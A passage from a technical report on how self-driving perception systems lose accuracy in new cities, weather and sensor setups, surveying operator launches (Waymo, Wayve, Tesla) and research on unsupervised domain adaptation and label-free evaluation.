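| New lidar | 65 | 50 |

If the losses added, the new lidar would score 60 in snow. The further 10-point loss is the interaction, which appears only when both changes are present.

The IoU threshold alone can produce an interaction between causes. If snow makes every predicted box 17% too small in length and the new lidar makes every box 17% too small in height, each error on its own leaves an IoU of 0.83, which passes a threshold of 0.7. Together they reduce the IoU to 0.83² ≈ 0.69, so every box fails.

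When the changes interact, the share of the drop due to snow depends on which change is counted first. If the snow is counted first, it accounts for 5 points and the lidar for 15, and in the other order the shares are reversed. Undoing either change alone recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the loss, so the two shares add up to 150%. For the same reason, although Wang and colleagues found that correct car sizes closed 89% of the gap from KITTI to Waymo, other causes could still account for much more than 11% of it.

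In real data too, the loss from one change can depend on another. In Richter and colleagues' recordings, testing on the better lidar raised the score by 25% or by 11%, depending on which lidar had supplied the training data. Yang and Bos found that deleting falling snow from the scans helped with the 64-beam lidar in Michigan but made almost no difference with CADC's 32-beam one. That comparison isolates the lidar's effect less well, because the snowfall was heavier in Michigan and only the CADC detectors had received extra training on local data.

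The accuracy lost when several shifts occur together can also be smaller than the sum of the losses from each shift alone. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained over 100,000 image classifiers, none of them for driving, and usually found lower accuracy under several shifts than under one. The exception was a misleading correlation in the training data, for example between an object's colour and its shape, which reduced accuracy so much by itself that adding another shift reduced it almost no further.

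A safety argument therefore cannot rely on the sum of losses from separate tests without evidence that the changes cause the same total loss when they occur together. In the invented example, the separate tests predict a total loss of 10 points, so the detector would seem to meet a requirement that allows a loss of 12, but it loses 20 in snow with the new lidar.

Testing the combination directly is also more precise than predicting its score. If each measured score has an independent standard error of s, the prediction 65 + 65 − 70 has a standard error of √3 s, or about 1.7s, while a direct test has a standard error of only s. But the recordings can be hard to get, since a lidar installed in April may not record any snow until December.

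Training can partly prepare a model for a combination of changes that nobody has recorded. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) learned each change in a pair separately, such as brightness and fog, and applied both to the training images. Accuracy on images with both changes was 5 to 35 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Measuring this gain still required test images with both changes.

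## What have operators done when moving to new cities and vehicles?

Commercial operators record far more driving than any public dataset contains, but they publish little about how well their systems perform after a move to a new city or vehicle. Their announcements usually give launch dates and the miles or hours driven, and rarely give error rates from before and after the move, so most of the evidence is about what the companies did rather than how much performance changed.

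### Waymo's first snowy city

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its service in places with little snow. The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, Waymo had not yet validated its vehicles for driverless operation in snow. The company brought cars to Denver that September and opened driverless rides there a year later. Denver gets about 56 inches (1.4 m) of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five inches, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

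Waymo's year of preparation in Denver included very little snow. Westword reported that the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century and that the cars had hardly encountered any winter weather. Waymo replied that one vehicle's experience benefits the whole fleet. In a statement to Denver7, it cited that season's lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company had already driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, with regular driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo used this driving to train its models. For validation, it combined road driving in snowy cities with closed-course tests of situations such as losing traction on ice, and simulations of rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. It did not say whether it set aside some snowy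 recordings for testing rather than training, and it gave no error rate in snow.

Tens of thousands of miles are enough to find common perception errors but not to measure the rate of serious crashes. In an April post, Waymo (2026) said its U.S. rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 92% below that of human drivers. It estimated that, at 4 million miles a week, it was preventing one such crash every 8 days. Those figures imply that human drivers have one such crash about every 4.2 million miles. Even if the risk were ten times higher in snow, an average human driver would probably cover 100,000 snowy miles without a serious crash.

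When Waymo opened in Denver, it had therefore driven there mostly in dry conditions and had gained most of its snow experience elsewhere. That may be adequate, but it leaves driving on Denver's streets in heavy snow largely untested. Waymo (2025) also planned to bring both Jaguars with its fifth-generation sensors and Zeekr vans with its sixth-generation sensors, and good results in snow with one set would not establish that the other performs well.

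### Left-hand traffic in Tokyo and London

Tokyo was Waymo's first city outside the United States. The Star's *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides* (2025) reported that the company sent 25 Jaguars there in April 2025, with human drivers, to map key areas and study local driving patterns. Waymo (2025) planned to turn the recordings into detailed 3D maps and use the maps to build a simulated Tokyo. The cars later drove themselves under supervision for about a year.

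In London, local drivers first drove tens of thousands of miles manually. Waymo used these drives to train its system in a simulated London, and in April 2026 it began letting the software drive with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo's plan for Germany also begins with mapping and human drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

| City | First local driving | Public rides without a driver |
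|---|---|---|
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Tokyo | April 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| London | Autumn 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
| Munich | Autumn 2026 | Planned for late 2027 |

Launching in Tokyo will have taken Waymo at least 20 months, and the date is not certain. In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (September 2026), the company made the launch conditional on regulatory approval and on completing its validation.

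In these announcements, Waymo published no safety result for either left-hand-traffic city. Its London post relies on the 92% figure, which comes from American roads, the source domain. That figure is a reason to trust the company's methods, but it does not measure how the system drives in London.

### A new set of sensors

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with its sixth-generation sensors. The new set has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one, each with a 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo also changed how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes the returns, and added radar algorithms for rain and snow. The sensors are fitted to two vehicles, the Ojai van (the renamed Zeekr) and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The number of cameras, their resolution, the lidar and the vehicle therefore changed together.

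Waymo says the new cameras outperform the old ones but gives no detection scores for either. The announcement also describes the system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles. Those miles came from earlier generations of the system, since driverless operation with the new sensors was only beginning. They are therefore better evidence for the driving software and the company's procedures than for perception with the new sensors.

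When Waymo moved the same sensor generation to another vehicle, the IONIQ 5, it started with autonomous driving under a specialist's supervision instead of going straight to driverless operation. Its announcements do not include how much driving the IONIQ 5 needed before the specialist could leave, which would be the most useful figure for other developers.

### Wayve's hours of local data

Wayve, a London company that licenses its driving system to carmakers, has published the most specific figures on local training data. Its end-to-end system does not use high-definition maps. In the table, the figures for the United States and a new vehicle come from EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, and those for Japan come from UKTN (2025) and EVMagz.

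| Move | Local data used for training | Stated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the United States | 100 hours | 5 times |
| Britain to the United States | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | 40 times |
| To a new vehicle | 100 hours | 8 times |
| To Japan | One month's collection, 1% of the data | 2 times |

These numbers are hard to interpret because Wayve did not state what it measured or the starting level. If a safety driver had to intervene every kilometre on the first American drives, a 40-fold improvement would mean one intervention every 40 km, but if the first interventions came every 100 km, it would mean one every 4,000 km. Wayve also did not make clear whether the 40-fold gain includes the earlier fivefold one. If it does, performance improved eightfold over the last 400 hours.

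Sources also differ slightly on the final level of performance. EV Magazine describes US performance as comparable to UK performance, while the company's announcement, carried by Automotive World, describes it as "approaching UK-equivalent performance".

Wayve also found that its system did three times better on its first drives in Germany than on its first drives in the United States. The company attributes this to more diverse training data. But Germany may have been easier simply because the system had already switched from driving on the left to driving on the right for the United States.

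Wayve's figures for Japan have a similar problem. It reported gains of up to 275% there, but also 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. Japanese data is unlikely to explain most of the gains in the other three, so some other improvement to the model probably raised performance in all four countries.

In 2025 Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve calls these drives "zero-shot", which Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan explains as driving "without city-specific fine-tuning before deployment". A zero-shot city can still have supplied training data. Wayve had sparse data from carmakers or other fleets for 47% of the cities, and no earlier data for 14%, or about 13 cities. Ontario Teachers' puts the later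 total above 500 cities.

The tour shows that a system can operate in many unfamiliar places with a person ready to take over, but Wayve's account gives no intervention rate. The average of about 110 hours per city is also a substantial amount of local testing.

Carmakers have not treated the tour as sufficient. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system in Japan by March 2028, but in July 2026 its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, was still assessing it closely (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Akashi called the system the "most advanced" but said it was hard to see how it works. Mercedes-Benz has signed an agreement to put the system in cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026). Even in London, Wayve's home city, the public rides that began in September 2026 kept a safety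 driver (News On Japan, *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year*, 2026).

### Tesla in Europe

Tesla's European launch is better documented because the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explained its assessment. RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, in April 2026 after examining it for more than 18 months. The system takes over many driving tasks, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

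RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes local evidence from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared data from test vehicles using the system with data from recent Teslas without it, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) gives a slightly lower distance of 1.6 million km and reports more than 400 compliance requirements.

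All of this evidence was for testing, and RDW does not say which European recordings Tesla used for training. In an earlier explanation, RDW warned that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, so Tesla's American results cannot simply be assumed to apply in Europe.

RDW did not publish crash or intervention rates for the two groups of cars, and says commercial confidentiality limits what it can disclose. In its earlier explanation, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in the later one it said only that the system was "at least as safe". Both times it credited the strict monitoring of the driver, so neither claim is about perception alone.

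The later explanation adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents", a term it does not define. The explanation followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, so most of that driving probably took place in spring and early summer. This makes it weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Finnish winter.

Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* reported that Nordic regulators had questioned whether the system was safe on icy roads, in emails that Reuters obtained. Jukka Juhola, a Finnish transport official, asked how a Tesla would handle an icy road at 50 mph (80 km/h), according to ArenaEV. RDW's account mentions tests in extreme weather but gives no separate result for ice.

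Finland nevertheless recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). That brought the total to eleven EU countries, which have just over 15% of the EU's population (Loupia, *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande*, 2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

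A local rule changed Tesla FSD more visibly than the weather did. The system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the Swedish Transport Administration wanted that function removed (Claims Journal, 2026). In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%, which lowered the maximum speed in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Better perception would not have settled this dispute, because a car can read the sign correctly and still exceed the limit.

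### Tesla in China and Baidu in Hong Kong

Tesla released a similar system in China in February 2025. A month earlier, its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that China did not let the company send its driving video abroad and that the United States did not let it train in China. Tesla had therefore used publicly available videos of Chinese streets, together with simulation, to teach the system local signs and rules. Musk said bus lanes, with their restricted hours, were particularly difficult. He gave no measured result, and drivers had to supervise the system.

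In 2023 Tesla also began replacing its camera sensors of about 1.2 megapixels with sensors of about 5 megapixels. Without detection scores for both sensor types on the same roads, outsiders cannot tell how much the change initially reduced performance.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, moved from right-hand to left-hand traffic when it entered Hong Kong. In November 2024 the city's Transport Department licensed ten of its vehicles for trials in North Lantau. The trials began with one car on the road at a time and a backup operator on board. These conditions limited the harm an error could cause, but they are not evidence of how often errors occurred.

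### A recall over school buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about twenty such cases that school year, and the federal road-safety regulator had opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta.

Waymo's school bus case suggests that a large total mileage can hide a weakness in an uncommon situation. There is little evidence that it was a failure to adapt to new cities, since every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo had driven under that rule for years. A developer arriving from Britain, which has no equivalent rule, would have even less reason to look for the weakness before launch.

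### Did any operator do without local driving?

No company in these cases removed the driver in a new city without first driving there. Waymo used simulation heavily in Tokyo and London to extend its local driving, basing the simulation on recordings made there. Snow in Denver is the nearest exception, because much of the experience of driving in snow had to come from other places.

Wayve and Tesla went further in training without local fleet data, Wayve in about 13 cities and Tesla in China. A human supervised the car in both cases, so the first local drives could serve as the test. If the driver is paying attention, an error is less likely to cause a crash than it would be in a driverless car.

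The boldest claim comes from Waabi, a self-driving truck developer, which says it moved its system to a new Volvo truck without any new real or simulated data. If true, that is far less new data than Wayve's 100 hours for a new vehicle, but the claim is the company's own. Checking it would require driving the same routes with the old and new trucks and counting the errors on each.

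## How much of the drop does unsupervised domain adaptation remove?

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, because recording a new city's streets is cheap compared with paying annotators to draw boxes on the recordings. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) distinguishes UDA from semi-supervised adaptation, which adds some target labels, and from test-time adaptation, which continues while the model is in use. In published results, the share of the gap that UDA closes ranges from more than 90% to below zero, meaning that adaptation made the model worse.

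### Aligning the features

If foggy and clear streets produced the same features in a detector's backbone, the later layers, trained on clear streets, would also work in fog. Adversarial alignment pursues this with a second network, the domain classifier D, which estimates the probability that a set of features came from the target domain. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, give its loss as

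L = −(1/B) Σ [dᵢ log D(θ(xᵢ)) + (1 − dᵢ) log(1 − D(θ(xᵢ)))],

where B is the number of images in a training step, θ(xᵢ) are the features of image i, and dᵢ is 0 for a source image and 1 for a target image. Each step makes three changes:

1. D changes to lower L, so it separates the two domains better.
2. The backbone changes to raise L, so its features reveal less about the domain.
3. The whole detector trains on the source labels, which keeps the features useful for finding objects.

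If the two domains supply equal numbers of images and D cannot distinguish them, D outputs ½ for every image and L is log 2, or about 0.69.

Alignment suits covariate shift, but under label shift it can cause errors. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the model will predict the same mix of classes in both. In the earlier two-wheeler example, motorcycles make up 50% of two-wheelers in the source city and 80% in the target city. With aligned features, a classifier that is always right in the source city will label only half of the target city's two-wheelers as motorcycles, so at least 30% of its predictions there will be wrong.

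### The mean-teacher loop

Most recent methods instead train the model on its own predictions. They begin with two copies of a source-trained detector, called the teacher and the student, and repeat four steps:

1. The teacher receives a target image, at most slightly altered, and its confident boxes become pseudo-labels. A typical confidence threshold is 0.8.
2. The student receives the same image with changed colours and erased patches, and trains to reproduce the pseudo-labels.
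3. The student also trains on labelled source images.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.

If α is 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's weights over the last thousand steps, so a few bad batches hardly change it. After training, developers keep the teacher and discard the student.

The loop works only if most of the pseudo-labels are right, and its results depend on the details of training. Kay and colleagues tested it on street images with artificial fog, where a source-only detector scored 59.1 AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. When the student's images were only flipped or rescaled, the loop scored 52.6, worse than no adaptation. Adding colour changes and erased patches raised the score to 63.1. Another version fell from 64.5 to 59.3 when it was trained without the labelled source images, losing almost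 all the benefit of adaptation. In the same tests, adversarial alignment alone scored 61.7, self-training alone 63.7, and the two together 63.9.

Voting can remove some wrong pseudo-labels. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Contrastive Learning*, Kaushik, Haala and Sörgel (2025) let several networks of different designs vote on the class of each lidar point. If three networks each erred independently on 20% of points in a two-class problem, the majority would err on 10.4%. But Kaushik and colleagues trained all their networks on the same German dataset, and voting cannot correct a mistake that all the networks learned from it.

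### Self-training on lidar boxes

*ST3D* adapted the idea to lidar, where a pseudo-label needs the right size as well as the right place. It first trains the detector on source scans, with the random scaling of labelled cars described earlier. The detector then processes the target scans. *ST3D* keeps the confident boxes, ignores doubtful ones during training, and compares the new boxes with those stored from earlier rounds. Where two boxes match, it keeps the better one, and it removes any box that repeatedly fails to reappear. The detector then trains on the stored boxes, and the cycle repeats.

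A pseudo-label in the right place can still have the wrong size. If the detector draws a 4.8 m box around a 4 m Volkswagen Golf, the next round of training reinforces the error. *SimFuse3D* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the pseudo-label's position. It searches the labelled source scans for a car whose points look similar and rotates that car to the right viewing angle. It then replaces the target car's points and estimated dimensions with the source car's points and true dimensions, so a small source car can stand in for a small target car.

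### Adapting while the vehicle drives

Test-time adaptation often changes only a network's normalisation layers. Such a layer converts a feature value x into

γ (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training data, and γ and β are learned. The adapted version uses the mean and standard deviation of recent images instead. Suppose fog changes every value x to 0.5x + 20. The mean becomes 0.5μ + 20 and the standard deviation 0.5σ, so the normalised value is the same as in clear air.

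This works for changes that affect the whole image in a regular way, such as contrast or brightness. But the mean also changes when a car leaves a crowded street for an empty motorway, and correcting for that may do harm. Liao and colleagues study this kind of adaptation for 3D detection, and Fang and colleagues study it for planners. The method needs no preparation in the new city, but the model on the road then differs from the one the developer tested. If an update makes detection worse, there are no labels with which to measure the decline.

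### Painting Singapore as Boston

A generative model can also redraw labelled source scenes in the style of the target city. *CityGen* projects the lane lines and labelled 3D boxes of a Singapore scene into each camera view. A vision-language model describes unlabelled images from Boston, and an image generator produces images that follow the Singapore layout and match those descriptions. The original labels still apply because the objects have not moved. The detector trains first on the synthetic images and then on the real ones from Singapore.

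*CityGen* also introduces CityTransfer-Bench, which trains models in Singapore and tests them in Boston on three tasks. The reference model trained on both cities.

| Task | Singapore only | With *CityGen* images | Both cities | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D detection, mAP | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| Map segmentation, mean IoU | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 23% |
| Planning, average error | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 0.87 m | 35% |

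The reference had more than twice as many real training samples, so part of each gap is due to the amount of data rather than the city. Some of the improvement is also not specific to Boston, since descriptions of Singapore still raised detection to 11.2 mAP, a rise of more than a third of the full gain. Two of the five other image generators in the comparison made the detector slightly worse.

The synthetic scenes look like Boston but keep Singapore's road layout, mix of road users and left-hand traffic. That may be why map segmentation, which depends most on layout, closed the smallest share of its gap. *CityGen* does not specify which cities' recordings trained the generator. The generator must be trained on scenes with labelled boxes, so if Boston was included, the experiment used target labels indirectly.

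### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a new meaning

None of these methods can learn that a label's meaning has changed. Imagine two possible target countries whose streets produce exactly the same images, but where the correct label differs for a share δ of them. An adaptation method receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same model. On every disputed image that model is wrong in at least one country, and its two error rates must satisfy

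error₁ + error₂ ≥ δ.

The error rate in one of the countries is therefore at least δ/2, however many images the developer records. Camera images of a sign may not show that its legal meaning differs between the countries. Unlabelled scans also don't show annotation rules, so a detector trained on KITTI cannot learn from them that ONCE's cyclist boxes leave out the rider.

Unsupervised adaptation has a better chance of correcting for differences in car size. These differences can cause a concept shift in the strict sense, because the correct box for the same partial view of a car may be shorter in Karlsruhe than in Phoenix. But some unlabelled scans show the full length of a car, which provides evidence about size.

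That evidence seems hard to use. In Lin and colleagues' results for nuScenes to KITTI, *ST3D* with the Voxel R-CNN detector closed 27% of the gap, and 72% when the researchers also supplied the average size of German cars. With PV-RCNN, the share rose similarly, from 26% to 73%. However, *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2026) lists the higher PV-RCNN score for *ST3D* without marking any use of size statistics. One of the two tables probably mislabels that score, so the Voxel R-CNN result is safer evidence.

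### Fair baselines shrink the gains

Strong image alterations and weight averaging need no target data, so a source-only model could use them too. Kay and colleagues found that earlier studies applied these techniques to the adapted model but not to the models it was compared with. Suppose a source-only model scores 52, an adapted one 62, and a source-only model trained with the same techniques 59. Seven of the ten points gained would then come from those techniques rather than from adaptation.

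When Kay and colleagues added the improvements to both models, the source-only model gained 7.2 points in artificial fog without any foggy training images, and the target-trained model gained 2.6. They then re-implemented five published methods under the same conditions. All five scored below the source-only model when adapting from video-game images to real streets. In artificial fog and on a set of sonar images of fish, they closed less than half of the gap between the source-only and target-trained models. None beat the target-trained model on any of the three benchmarks.

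Their own method, ALDI++, did much better. It was the only one to beat the source-only model on the video-game benchmark, and it came within 0.4 points of the target-trained model in fog and within 0.9 on the sonar images. With a backbone pretrained on a different dataset, it beat the target-trained model in fog. The fog benchmark is an easy case, however, because its images show the same streets as the source images, with artificial fog added. Kay and colleagues regard all these scores as upper bounds because they, like everyone else in the field, used labelled target data to choose the settings and final version of each model.

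Adaptation helps less when the backbone is better. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods for image classification. For a model trained on photographs and tested on clip art, the best method raised accuracy by 20% relative to source-only training with ResNet-50, an older backbone, but by only 7% with the newer Swin. Without adaptation, Swin reached 55.5%, above the 54.5% of the best adapted ResNet-50 model. Kay and colleagues saw the same pattern in detection. Upgrading an older backbone should probably come before adaptation.

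More unlabelled data hardly helped either. In Kalluri and colleagues' tests, discarding 75% of the unlabelled target images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while doubling the number of labelled source images raised target accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that the training objective is the bottleneck, because the domain classifier stopped improving after about a quarter of the images. They tested only classification, but if the same holds for driving, a fleet that records a new city for a year would gain little over one that records it for three months, unless the extra months bring new conditions.

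### The best lidar results

UDA looks strongest on lidar detection of cars. Zhao and colleagues' method, MMAssist, also uses camera images during training. It aligns the lidar features of each car with features from a large pretrained vision model and with a text description of the car. For distant cars, it also takes pseudo-labels from a pretrained image detector. The finished detector needs only lidar. The table shows the share of the gap in 3D AP that *ST3D* closed in 2021, followed by the share that MMAssist closed.

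| Move | PV-RCNN | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI | 74%, then 90% | 15%, then 84% | 60%, then 93% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 71%, then 84% | 20%, then 75% | 75%, then 93% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 9%, then 32% | 18%, then 49% | 17%, then 42% |

For the move from nuScenes to KITTI, Lin and colleagues' newer method reports similar figures, 85% with PV-RCNN and 82% with Voxel R-CNN.

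Adaptation clearly works better on moves to KITTI, where much of the error before adaptation came from boxes of the wrong size. From Waymo to nuScenes, cars are similar in size but the lidar is much sparser, and even the best result in Zhao and colleagues' comparison closed only 53% of the gap. In lidar point segmentation, by contrast, *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) found that models trained without any target data transferred much better between Waymo and nuScenes than to or from KITTI. A good result on one pair of datasets or one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

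Lin and colleagues also tested larger changes of viewpoint, from a car's lidar to one on a drone or a four-legged robot. With Voxel R-CNN, their method closed between 46% and 80% of the gap. With PV-RCNN, it beat the target-trained detector in three of the four transfers, which suggests that this detector was a weak reference. In the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, MMAssist's version of SECOND-IoU also beat the target-trained one, scoring 86.9 against 83.3 in bird's-eye view, which amounts to closing 123% of the gap. The target-trained detector was trained without MMAssist's additional signals, and Kay and colleagues criticise this kind of unequal comparison.

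Average scores also obscure poor results on distant cars. Zhao and colleagues adapted a PointPillars detector from Waymo to KITTI with the help of pseudo-labels from images. Its 3D AP was then 58.4 within 30 m, 27.9 between 30 and 60 m, and 0.7 beyond 60 m. They do not report scores by distance for a detector trained with KITTI labels, so it is unclear how much of this decline any training could prevent.

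### Unstable gains and losses at home

*Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) repeated *ST3D*'s adaptation from Waymo to KITTI with PV-RCNN and reported results from the worst training epoch (one pass through the training data) as well as the best. These are the 3D AP scores for cars within 30 m.

| Detector | AP |
|---|---|
| Source-only | 25.1 |
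| Source-only with random object scaling | 46.6 |
| *ST3D*, worst epoch | 50.9 |
| *ST3D*, best epoch | 67.3 |
| Target-trained | 91.2 |

The best epoch closed 64% of the gap when measured from the plain source-only model. But random object scaling uses no target data, so by Kay and colleagues' standard it belongs in the baseline. With scaling in the baseline, adapting to the unlabelled German scans closed 46% of the remaining gap in the best epoch and 10% in the worst. In bird's-eye view, the worst epoch scored slightly below that baseline.

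The spread was even wider with less data. Using one random quarter of the KITTI scans, *ST3D* scored 27.9 in one epoch and 60.9 in another. One sample of a tenth of the scans gave the highest score of all, 77.4. Zhang and colleagues needed target labels to tell the good epoch from the bad one. Choosing among adapted models without labels is a separate problem, and a developer who has to do so might deploy the bad one.

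Adaptation also reduced performance in the source domain. As *ST3D*'s score on KITTI rose, its score on Waymo fell well below the original detector's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method moves the detector's competence to a new place instead of extending it. *ST3D*'s self-training stage uses only target scans, so mixing in labelled source scans, as the mean-teacher loop does, might reduce the drop on Waymo. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, a company expanding from Phoenix to Karlsruhe would be wise to keep the old detector for Phoenix.

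### Adaptation that made things worse

*GeoNet* tested eight adaptation methods, including adversarial alignment, on photographs of places and objects, adapting from the United States to Asia and from Asia to the United States. In all 32 comparisons, the adapted model had lower top-1 accuracy than a model trained only on the source region. When models trained on American photographs of places were tested on Asian ones, accuracy was 36.3% without adaptation, compared with 49.6% for a model trained on Asian photographs. The best adapted model reached 34.7%, widening the gap by 12%, and plain adversarial alignment reached 29.6%, widening it by 50%.

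Kalluri and colleagues later found the same failure. They tried four methods on the American and Asian pictures of places, each with three pretrained backbones, and all twelve combinations did worse than no adaptation. The choice of backbone mattered more, since pretraining on a million pictures of places instead of general objects raised accuracy without adaptation from 34.6% to 42.0%.

Many of the tested methods try to make the two domains' features match, even though the continents differ in label distribution, design and background. The lidar studies had a much simpler task, with one class and a largely geometric error. Driving perception in a new country involves both kinds of problem. UDA might correct the predicted size of cars there but fail to improve, or even worsen, the recognition of unfamiliar vehicles and signs.

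### Compared with target labels

Few of these studies compare unlabelled data with a small labelled set. Wang and colleagues found that ten labelled scenes did better than correcting for average car size. This is still one of the clearest comparisons, although the correction uses no target scans.

Yasarla and colleagues tested RoCA, an adaptation method for planners, with and without target labels. RoCA stores a set of typical driving situations, each with a matching path. It compares a new scene with them and predicts a path and a measure of uncertainty. Without labels, the planner trains on these predicted paths, with the uncertainty guiding which scenes it learns from. When the planner moved from simulation to nuScenes, its average error was 0.68 m before adaptation, 0.52 m after adaptation without labels, and 0.44 m with them. Adaptation without labels therefore gave two thirds of the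 improvement that labels gave.

Without adaptation, SparseDrive's error after the move from Boston to Singapore was 0.90 m. Ordinary fine-tuning with labels reduced it to 0.55 m, and RoCA with labels reduced it to 0.49 m. Labels are also cheaper for a planner than for a detector, because the path that the human driver took is recorded automatically. When Yasarla and colleagues used the uncertainty to choose which target recordings to label, the planner improved more than with a random choice.

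## Can performance in a new domain be measured without labels?

A developer who has unlabelled recordings from a new city may want to know whether they differ from the training data, how accurate the model is on them, and which of several adapted models is best. Unlabelled data can show fairly reliably that the recordings differ. Estimating accuracy and choosing a model both depend on assumptions that the developer cannot check with the same data.

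### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A simple method uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it ranks highest, and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Other methods measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement for a detector as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. At ten images a second, one false alarm per hundred images would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

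Statistical tests compare whole batches instead of single images. Maximum mean discrepancy maps each input x to features φ(x) and measures the distance between the two averages:

MMD² = ‖mean of φ(x) in the source − mean of φ(x) in the target‖².

The proxy A-distance trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is ε, the distance is

d = 2(1 − 2ε),

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. The road-test classifier described earlier, which was right 53.4% of the time for two weeks in one region, would give a distance of only 0.14. Even so, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* could trace such small differences to more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the car.

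Statistical significance is a poor guide to a shift's importance. With 10,000 test recordings, the standard error of that 53.4% would be 0.5 percentage points, so even a barely visible shift would be highly significant. More data would strengthen the evidence that the shift is real without showing whether it affects detection.

In a lane-detection study, some large changes in conditions did little harm to performance, while some smaller ones did a lot. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained a lane detector on one condition at a time from OpenLane, a public driving dataset, and tested it on others in *LanePerf*. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

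| Trained on | Score in the same condition | Scores in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residential streets | 0.60 | Highways 0.60, suburbs 0.57, urban streets 0.41, car parks 0.37 |
| Clear weather | 0.61 | Fog 0.63, cloudy 0.55, overcast 0.54, rain 0.47 |
| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn or dusk 0.56 |

Moving from day to night lowered the score by only 0.02, even though it changes almost every pixel. The score fell by 0.19 between residential and urban streets, which look much more alike than day and night do. Some of that drop may come from urban lanes being harder for any model to detect, since the study included no model trained on urban streets for comparison.

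The effect of a change also depends on the task. Darkness hardly affected this lane detector, but it badly hurt a segmentation network trained in normal conditions and tested in *ACDC*. A test that uses only the images would flag darkness equally in both cases, and it would miss a pure concept shift, which leaves the images unchanged.

### Two cities with the same images

Unlabelled images alone cannot determine a model's accuracy, as the earlier example of distant two-wheelers shows. Suppose a model classifies two-wheelers as bicycles or motorcycles and always answers "bicycle" when the shape is too distant to tell. In the source city, half of those distant shapes are bicycles, and the model is right 90% of the time overall. Cities A and B produce identical images.

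| Appearance | Share in source city | Share in A and B | Correct answers in A | Correct answers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a bicycle | 40% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Clearly a motorcycle | 40% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Too distant to tell | 20% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 84% | 90% |

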